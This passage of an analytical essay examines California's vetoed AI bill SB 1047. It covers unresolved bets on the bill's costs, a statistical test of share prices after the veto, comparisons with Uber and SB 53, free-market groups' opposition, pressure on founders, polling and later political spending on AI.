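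The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 looks much lighter, since its promise of outside audits is voluntary. The veto left room for such a promise, but the events of that summer are a more likely reason for it than anything that happened in California. The companies were also dealing with a government that had recently taken two models off the market with a letter. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, had already called the June framework "voluntary" in name only. Companies cannot look up what will happen if they disappoint the White House, whereas SB 1047 would have listed their duties in a statute and capped the penalties for breaking it.

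## What the bill would have cost the industry

Opponents of SB 1047 often predicted that it would devastate AI development in California. Alexander and Mowshowitz offered to bet against such predictions, and after the veto Alexander checked share prices to see whether investors had believed the opponents.

### The bets

Alexander ended *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* by offering to bet on three outcomes if the bill passed. He expected that no big AI company would leave California, that Meta would keep releasing open models in the near term, and that companies would not report compliance spending that took up a large part of their budgets and far exceeded what they already spent. In August, Mowshowitz offered to bet against anyone who thought start-ups would leave the state.

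The bet on whether companies would leave California would have revealed little about the bill's cost. As Simon Last pointed out, the bill would still have applied to a developer that moved its headquarters, so even a company that found it ruinous would have had little reason to leave. Alexander seems to have overlooked this, because he joked in the same post that a company selling AI for building nuclear weapons could base itself in another state.

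The bet on Meta was more informative, but it covered only the period before models could make nuclear weapons or hack the power grid. Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking skills in April 2026, so that period may have lasted only about two years. The two sides could also have disagreed about Meta's motives. In July 2025, with no such law in force, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open. If SB 1047 had been law by then, its opponents would surely have blamed it for Meta's caution.

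Alexander's third bet came closest to addressing cost, but he did not say how much was "large". Companies would also have had to decide how much of their existing testing to count as compliance.

All these bets depended on the bill becoming law, so the veto left them unresolved, and in such cases both sides normally keep their money. Mowshowitz's prediction market on whether an audit would cost less than $500,000 also went unresolved. He thought the market's odds were too low because traders are reluctant to tie up money for long to earn a small profit. At $500,000 a year, two years of audits would have cost $1 million, or 1 percent of the cost of computing for the cheapest model the bill would have covered.

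Delays, which none of the bets covered, could have cost far more than audits. If a model earns $1 billion a year, a month's delay loses about $83 million in sales. Mowshowitz accepted that the bill would slow frontier models slightly at first, but he thought developers might more than make up the time by learning from each other's safety work and avoiding major setbacks.

### The stock market after the veto

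Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, so investors could not react until Monday, 30 September 2024. Alexander looked at four companies: Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures Nvidia's chips), Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft. By his figures, their shares rose by about 0.5 percent on average, as did the NASDAQ, an index dominated by technology companies. *Stock Market Update* (2024), a closing report from the financial news service Briefing.com, puts the index's rise at 0.4 percent.

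Some people objected that investors had already allowed for the veto. Alexander replied that a prediction market had given the bill a 33 percent chance the day before, so the share price should still have reflected about a third of the expected damage.

If investors give the bill a one-in-three chance of becoming law, share prices will already reflect a third of the loss it would cause, and a veto should reverse this. A share worth $100 without the law and $70 with it would trade at about $90 before the decision and rise 11 percent to $100 after a veto. Alexander saw no rise beyond the market's and concluded that investors had not expected serious damage.

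The size of the loss the test could have detected depends on how much shares move on an ordinary day. This is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical move. *Deep Learning Enhanced Multivariate GARCH* (2025) gives an average daily standard deviation of 1.85 percent and a maximum of 3.82 percent for 250 large American companies. *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (2026) reports an annual standard deviation of 31.5 percent for 115 large companies, or about 2 percent a day.

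By the usual statistical standard, an effect must be about 2.8 standard deviations for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The table applies that rule to a bill with a one-in-three chance of becoming law.

| Shares tested | Daily standard deviation | Rise the test would probably detect | Corresponding loss from the law (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical large company | 1.85% | 5.2% | About 15% |
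| The most volatile of the 250 | 3.82% | 10.7% | About 30% |
| Average of four typical companies that move independently | 0.93% | 2.6% | About 8% |

The last row is closest to what Alexander did, but it is optimistic because AI news tends to move his four companies together and Nvidia is much more volatile than a typical large company. Comparing them with the NASDAQ removes some of the shared movement. A realistic threshold is probably between 8 and 15 percent. The four companies were worth roughly $9 trillion together, so even an 8 percent loss would have been about $700 billion.

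The test therefore counts against predictions that the bill would cripple the largest technology companies, if investors judged the bill correctly. But it could not have detected ordinary compliance costs. If Alphabet had expected to spend $100 million a year on compliance forever, the present value of that spending would have been about $2 billion at a 5 percent discount rate, or 0.1 percent of the company's value, so the veto would have raised its share price by about 0.03 percent.

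Even the threshold of 8 to 15 percent may be too low, because investors may have thought the bill less likely to become law than Alexander assumed. Polymarket traders gave it a 20 percent chance on 17 September. If investors still believed that on the eve of the veto, the threshold was between 13 and 25 percent. Newsom also promised to keep working on AI legislation, so the veto removed only part of the risk of regulation.

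Other news affected the same shares that day. On the Friday before the veto, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators were steering companies away from Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia fell 2.2 percent that Friday and another 2 percent before the market opened on Monday, according to Fortune (2024), and TSMC was down too. The bad news from China could have hidden any relief over the veto. On Monday afternoon, the chair of the Federal Reserve suggested that interest rates would fall more slowly than traders expected, and the whole market dipped before recovering.

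The estimate also depends on which companies are chosen. *Stock Market Update* reports that Alphabet rose 1.2 percent and Meta 0.9 percent, both more than the NASDAQ, while Amazon fell 0.9 percent. All three companies had opposed the bill. Their differences from the NASDAQ are well within a normal day's movement, but an opponent of the bill could attribute Alphabet's and Meta's entirely to the veto. The opponent could then calculate that the law would have cost Alphabet about 2.3 percent of its value and Meta about 1.5 percent, though the same method implies that it would have benefited Amazon.

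Researchers usually get around this problem by combining many events and many companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around the release of major AI models. After releases by five leading developers, the shares most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive by 1.7 percent over five days. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the gap to 0.9 percent, which was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Alexander had a single event and four companies, so he was unlikely to detect an effect of that size.

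Investors may also have had mixed feelings about the veto. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to study how news about AI risks affects share returns, and finds that investors price at least one kind of risk. It associates one group of articles, on subjects close to governance and regulation, with clearer rules and less uncertainty about policy. The veto spared companies the cost of SB 1047 but left them unsure what California would do next. If investors disliked that uncertainty, they would have been less relieved by the veto.

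### Start-ups and open models

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private companies in 2024, so the developers that depended most on frontier models had no public share price. Microsoft had a large investment in OpenAI but earned most of its money from other sources.

Alexander argued that Nvidia's share price would reflect harm to start-ups, because Nvidia sells them chips, but small customers have little effect on a company worth about $3 trillion. If the affected start-ups accounted for 5 percent of Nvidia's sales and the bill made them buy 20 percent fewer chips, Nvidia's sales would fall by 1 percent, and the veto would raise its share price by only about 0.3 percent. Even that estimate is probably too high, because in 2024 Nvidia could have sold many of those chips to other customers.

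Share prices are an even worse measure of the harm from losing open models. People who download a model for free get most of its value, and their loss would not appear in any company's profits. Some listed companies might gain if a free competitor disappeared, so an investor who expected the bill to weaken open models could have expected it to help Alphabet.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that SB 1047 would have given large companies a regulatory moat. If investors had believed this, the veto should have lowered those companies' share prices. Alphabet's shares rose, which doesn't support the claim, but one day's prices can't rule out a small moat or a small cost.

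### The comparison with Uber

Alexander anticipated the objection that one state's law might be too minor to move share prices. Relying on two other people, he wrote that Uber's shares rose 35 percent when California voters approved Proposition 22 in November 2020. The measure exempted companies such as Uber and Lyft from a law that would have treated their drivers as employees. He argued that if SB 1047 was going to be as bad for AI companies as that law was for Uber, their shares should have jumped by a similar amount after the veto.

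Reports from 4 November 2020, the day after the vote, give much smaller figures. Before the market opened, Uber was up 12 percent according to Wahba's *Uber and Lyft shares soar after a California labor-protections vote* (2020) and 14 percent according to Bloomberg's *Uber, Lyft Shares Jump as Companies Win Vote Over Drivers* (2020). The Detroit Bureau had it up 12.6 percent in early afternoon, at $40.30. Mohamed's *Uber and Lyft gain $13 billion in combined market value* gives the highest figure, a rise of as much as 18 percent during the day. Alexander's 35 percent would have taken the shares to about $48. His figure may cover several days, but Uber was due to publish its quarterly results on 5 November, so a longer period would have included other news about the company.

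Not all of the rise on 4 November was due to California's law either. Technology shares in general rose that day, after the presidential election. Bloomberg also noted that investors were thinking about New York, Illinois and other states that had considered stronger protections for drivers.

The smaller figure still supports Alexander's main point. If investors had given Proposition 22 an even chance, a 14 percent rise would imply that its defeat would have cost Uber about a quarter of its value. If SB 1047 had been that damaging and had a one-in-three chance of taking effect, share prices should have risen about 9 percent when Newsom vetoed it. None of Alexander's four companies rose nearly that much, and random movement is unlikely to have hidden such a rise in all four.

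But SB 1047 could have been much less harmful than the gig-work law and still have cost more than it was worth. Uber's business depended on drivers who were not employees, and Bloomberg reports that the gig companies spent about $200 million campaigning to keep it that way. Alphabet and Microsoft had many sources of income that SB 1047 would not have affected.

### What SB 53 can add

AP reported that the NASDAQ rose 0.48 percent on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, California's later law, but the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed it. Dean Ball had put the chance of a signature at about 75 percent that summer. If investors agreed, share prices already reflected about three quarters of any cost they expected from the law, and only the remaining quarter could affect prices when Newsom signed it.

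AI companies' behaviour is more informative. Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect, and the leading developers have kept releasing new models every few months. None of them is known to have left California because of the law. No large developer appears to have published its compliance costs, so Alexander's third bet would still be hard to settle.

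This experience is evidence for the supporters' view that writing and publishing a safety plan is a small burden for a company that trains frontier models. Most of these companies already had such plans, partly because of the promises they made in Seoul in 2024. SB 1047 would also have applied mostly to companies that already had plans.

SB 53 requires neither outside audits nor customer checks at computing clusters, so it provides no evidence of what either would cost. Without audits, SB 53 could also look cheap partly because companies are doing less than it requires.

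SB 53 also gives a developer much less reason to hold back a model than SB 1047 would have. SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on training compute could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation that caused harm, plus damages. A company that releases an open model under SB 53 might have kept it private under SB 1047, so its decision today cannot settle Alexander's bet on Meta.

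## How divided the free-market side was

Free-market advocacy organisations hardly disagreed about SB 1047. The views of Musk, Buterin, Mowshowitz and Alexander made the free-market side look more divided than it was, because all four have large audiences.

### Institutions and individuals

Free-market groups signed two joint letters. The first, which the International Center for Law & Economics published in the late spring or early summer of 2024, had ten signatories. Nine signed for eight organisations, and the tenth was Vance Ginn, a former chief economist at the White House budget office. The second, which the trade association NetChoice (2024) published, came from eight organisations and asked Newsom to veto the bill. It went out on 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Think-tank staff also signed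 the open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* as individuals.

| Free-market group | First joint letter | August veto letter | Staff on the open letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | Yes | No | 5 |
| ALEC Action | Yes | No | 0 |
| American Consumer Institute | Yes | No | 0 |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Yes | No | 1 |
| International Center for Law & Economics | Yes | No | 0 |
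| R Street Institute | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| TechFreedom | No | Yes | 0 |
| Libertas Institute | No | No | 2 |
| National Taxpayers Union Foundation | No | No | 1 |

The table leaves out the business and start-up associations that made up most of the August list, as well as signatories that are harder to classify, such as the Center for Data Innovation and the Digital First Project. The Foundation for American Innovation signed neither joint letter, but Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes it as an opponent. The foundation called the bill's measures "ostensibly reasonable" and the enforcement "chillingly vague". Counting it and the Reason Foundation, at least eleven free-market groups opposed the bill.

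No comparable free-market group is known to have supported the bill, though its sponsors had good reason to publicise one. Economic Security Project Action, one of the sponsors, claimed more than 100 endorsements from organisations and companies in its press release *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Its examples included Notion, the actors' union, parents' groups and academics, but no free-market group.

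The split was therefore between institutions and a few individuals, though many other individuals, including Cowen, Ball and Thierer, sided with the institutions. Think tanks that have argued for years against regulating technology in advance probably find it harder to make an exception than bloggers, who can judge each bill separately. The institutions also saw less reason to make an exception. The August signatories called the harms "entirely theoretical", so they did not have to weigh economic freedom against an expected catastrophe.

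The bill's supporters were closer to free-market principles than its opponents were on one provision, the public computing cluster CalCompute, which Mowshowitz disliked. The August letter's signatories complained that amendments had reduced CalCompute to "a mere feasibility study". The Senate Judiciary Committee had already recorded that one of them, Chamber of Progress, praised the cluster while opposing the rest of the bill.

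The first joint letter contained a better argument, which Buterin made separately after the veto. Its signatories wrote that because computing gets cheaper, one company might cross the $100 million threshold and be covered by the law, while a competitor trained a similar model six months later for less and was not covered. They also conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, though they expected it to phase out open models near the frontier.

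### Who took part in the argument

In late August 2024, Mowshowitz wrote that the online debate had always been between libertarians and "more extreme libertarians". He added that everyone involved hated regulation but the public did not.

This fairly describes a small circle of writers. Mowshowitz, Alexander and Ball had all attacked regulation elsewhere, and they argued about SB 1047 mainly with each other and with people who distrusted the government even more than they did.

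It does not fit the wider group that took part. Only nine of the 228 signatures on the open letter came from staff of the free-market groups in the table. Most of the rest came from founders, engineers, investors and academics, and the letter described the signers as "all for thoughtful regulation of AI". Some left messages for Newsom asking for a different kind of regulation. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, wrote "Regulate use cases", the approach that both Ball and Mowshowitz feared. Vivian Shen, who runs two start-ups, introduced herself as a lifelong Democrat who wanted her party to stay pro-business. Scott Brennan, a publisher, was unusual in asking for less regulation in general.

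Unions and progressive groups campaigned for the bill, and few of them are hostile to regulation. Mowshowitz was describing the people he argued with online, most of whom had no vote and little influence in Sacramento.

Ball exaggerated in the opposite direction when he wrote, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, that "almost all other relevant parties" outside effective altruism had opposed the bill for months. He listed academics, venture capitalists, founders, large technology companies and congressional Democrats. The list supports his claim about the technology industry, but it leaves out the unions, and the founders of Notion were not obviously effective altruists.

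### Pressure on investors and founders

The near-unanimity among investors may not have been entirely voluntary. After Anthropic's favourable letter to Newsom, a prominent opponent called for a boycott of the company in a post that, by Mowshowitz's count, got more than 600,000 views. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned Anthropic that its business customers were "actively paying attention to how decelerationist your policy people make you". In this circle, "decelerationist" is an insult for someone who wants to slow AI down.

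Mowshowitz took Tan's remark as a threat. He believed that investors and founders who said the wrong thing about AI safety risked losing friends and funding, and that this partly explained why so many people in venture capital thought everyone opposed the bill.

His best evidence came from an opponent, Brian Chau, who ran a lobby group called Alliance for the Future and had signed the open letter. In *E/acc Cancel Culture?*, Chau wrote that he instinctively disliked the call for a boycott. It reminded him of "purity spirals", in which people gain status by denouncing others and innocent people become scapegoats. (E/acc, short for effective accelerationism, is a movement for faster technological progress.)

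Mowshowitz accused Tan of doing exactly what Chau had warned about, but Chau disagreed. His warning had been more about whom to target than about boycotts themselves, and he wrote that he "entirely" endorsed Tan's position because companies should face a cost for supporting such laws. He considered Anthropic, Wiener, Hendrycks and the foundation Open Philanthropy suitable targets for a boycott. He wanted to spare anonymous accounts, people with no power and people who stayed out of politics, and he was reluctant to single out Anthropic's employees because they disagreed among themselves.

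A free-market opponent can defend this consistently, since customers may take their business wherever they like. But the pressure makes it harder to learn what founders believed. Y Combinator funds many start-ups, so a founder who wanted its goodwill had a reason to keep quiet. Only three start-ups were prominent supporters. Others may have been afraid, or most founders may have sincerely disliked the bill. Nobody has publicly identified a founder who lost funding over the bill. The threats also didn't change Anthropic's course, since it went on to endorse SB 53.

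### A pro-growth conference

People talked more freely in person. In October 2024, a few weeks after the veto, Alexander attended the first conference on progress studies. Cowen and the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison had proposed the field in 2019 to work out what makes societies richer and healthier. Alexander described the conference in *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*.

Many speakers attacked overregulation, but Alexander wrote that "this wasn't a libertarian conference". Everyone agreed that the government should protect safety and the environment but thought existing rules did it badly. For example, Congress banned supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, and the ban also covers newer aircraft that make hardly any noise. The participants would have preferred a limit on noise.

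Alexander expected such people to want faster AI development, but found them "more subdued". Most of those he spoke to worried about safety and took seriously the idea that AI might rapidly improve itself. Most still supported AI, which he attributed to a loyalty to progress that he admitted sharing.

At a session on SB 1047, lobbyists and other experts on California argued heatedly about whether the legislature passes almost anything and leaves the governor to decide. They agreed only on their respect for Wiener, which was shared "even among people whose careers centered around thwarting him".

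Alexander supported the bill and acknowledged that he might have drifted towards people who shared his worries. He did not record how many of them had wanted Newsom to sign it, so his notes are evidence that fear of AI was common among people who disliked regulation, but not that those people supported the bill. The notes also suggest that the boycott calls poorly reflected how pro-growth people talked about AI among themselves.

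### The polls

Ball's August article also mocked Wiener for believing that a vast majority of Californians supported the bill. A month later, Ball helped test that belief by agreeing on the wording of a poll with the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants more AI regulation, after critics had complained about AIPI's earlier polls. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

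Two of AIPI's own surveys had found similar majorities (*California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* and *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*). The only known poll to find more opponents than supporters, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), reported 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. Garrison Lovely, writing in The American Prospect, traced that poll to the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill.

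| Date in 2024 | Who was behind the poll | Sample | For | Against | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor | California voters | 77% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 59% | 20% | 44% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | 57% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | Not reported |
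| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor | 1,136 voters nationwide | 80% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 13–14 September | AIPI and Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | 53% |

The Chamber's result depended on its wording. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would make "small startup companies" liable for tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. In fact, the bill's $100 million threshold exempted nearly all small start-ups. The question included no argument for the bill. Even so, more than half of respondents did not oppose it.

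AIPI's July question was fairer but still favored the bill. It included arguments from both sides, including the accusation that supporters were "fear mongering", but it described SB 1047 as a law to test advanced AI and to hold developers liable if they "did not take appropriate precautions", which few people would oppose. The question that Ball helped write mentioned audits, a new state board, lawsuits by the attorney general and the danger to open-source AI. Support was about the same as in July, so AIPI's earlier wording does not explain the majority.

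That support was not very deep. When AIPI asked voters in July whether legislators should vote for the bill, 47 percent said yes and 15 percent no, but 38 percent were unsure (AIPI 2024). Almost half said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would not affect their vote.

Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats but leaned towards the bill. In July they supported it by 44 to 33 percent, a lead small enough to be due to chance in a subgroup of that poll. Later polls found clearer majorities. Republicans also favoured the proposed Frontier Model Division by 36 to 23 percent, with 41 percent unsure. The published results do not list libertarians or other market-minded voters separately, and party affiliation is a poor substitute. The polls show that most Republican voters in California did not share free-market organisations' opposition to SB 1047, but they do not show whether people with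 those organisations' principles disagreed with them about the bill.

Technology workers supported the bill by 64 to 17 percent in July, a wider margin than among other voters. AIPI did not publish how many technology workers it interviewed, but the percentages imply about 100, roughly a tenth of the sample, which would put the margin of error on each figure at around 16 points. The lead is too large to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. These were ordinary employees, most of whom would never have needed a venture capitalist's approval, so the result does not show what founders privately thought.

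### What Musk's endorsement changed

Musk's post brought the bill two days of headlines. Alexander had hoped it would weaken the charge of nanny-state politics, but there is little sign that it did. The August veto letter, sent two days after the post, compared the bill to European regulation and did not mention Musk. Some messages on the open letter still called the bill regulatory capture by large companies. One signatory, Travis Porco, used the endorsement to argue for a veto, writing that it was "small wonder California haters love it", apparently referring to Musk.

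Journalists did report a division inside the technology industry. Fortune (2024), covering the veto, described months of debate "within the tech community". But Anthropic's letter had already given journalists a reason to report a division five days before Musk's post endorsing the bill. The American Prospect called his endorsement a surprise, gave it one paragraph and otherwise told the story as a rich industry's attempt to kill a popular bill. It also reported that Hendrycks had written in Time that he and Musk spoke about the bill a few days before the endorsement.

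Two questions in the poll that Ball helped write offer a rough test of whether Musk's name persuaded voters. One gave only the arguments for and against the bill. The other added that Musk, Hinton, the Los Angeles Times and a large union supported it, and that Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor opposed it.

| Sided with the bill's supporters | Arguments only | Arguments and names |
|---|---|---|
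| Democrats | 61% | 50% |
| Republicans | 46% | 47% |
| All voters | 54% | 48% |

Republican support hardly moved, while Democratic support fell by 11 points. The bill may have lost more Democrats through Pelosi's opposition than it gained Republicans through Musk's support. But the two questions also used different arguments, and nobody can separate Musk's effect from that of the other names.

There is also no evidence that Musk changed votes in the legislature. The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, three months before he spoke. After his endorsement it approved the final version 29 to 9, by Alexander's count, so opposition there had grown. In the Assembly, FastDemocracy lists two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the 48 members in favour. Neither is known to have credited Musk, and the bill needed only 41 votes. If the legislature passes almost anything, as some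 people at the progress conference claimed, no endorsement was likely to matter much.

The bill's supporters needed to persuade Newsom, and Musk was badly placed to do it because he had spent the summer attacking California's government. The bill's opponents had better connections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of the state's Covid rules, and Y Combinator hired its first California lobbyist, who also had close ties to the governor. Newsom's published reasons for the veto concern the bill's design, so the effect of this lobbying is uncertain too.

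### New alignments in 2025 and 2026

The division had changed by late 2025. Musk stayed silent on SB 53, and Buterin shifted his focus to liability. On the free-market side, Ball and, more cautiously, the Reason Foundation welcomed SB 53 as a narrow state law on frontier AI.

The industry groups' positions changed less. Anthropic, labour unions and AI safety groups supported SB 53, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had signed the August 2024 veto letter, opposed it, according to the California Assembly. NetChoice, which also signed the letter, lobbied against New York's RAISE Act and then pressed Governor Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Since the RAISE Act resembles SB 53, the changes that satisfied Ball were evidently not enough for NetChoice.

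Meanwhile, the main dispute moved to Washington, over whether Congress should override state AI laws altogether. Many Republican voters again disagreed with their party's deregulators. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found in 2025 that Republicans opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules by 50 to 31 percent. In June 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) polled the California district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican who was co-writing a new pre-emption bill. It reported that 56 percent of respondents opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. Both organisations were campaigning against pre-emption, so their polls warrant some of the same suspicion as the Chamber's 2024 poll.

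Technology companies and investors also began spending heavily on elections, backing opposing sides. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposed strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.
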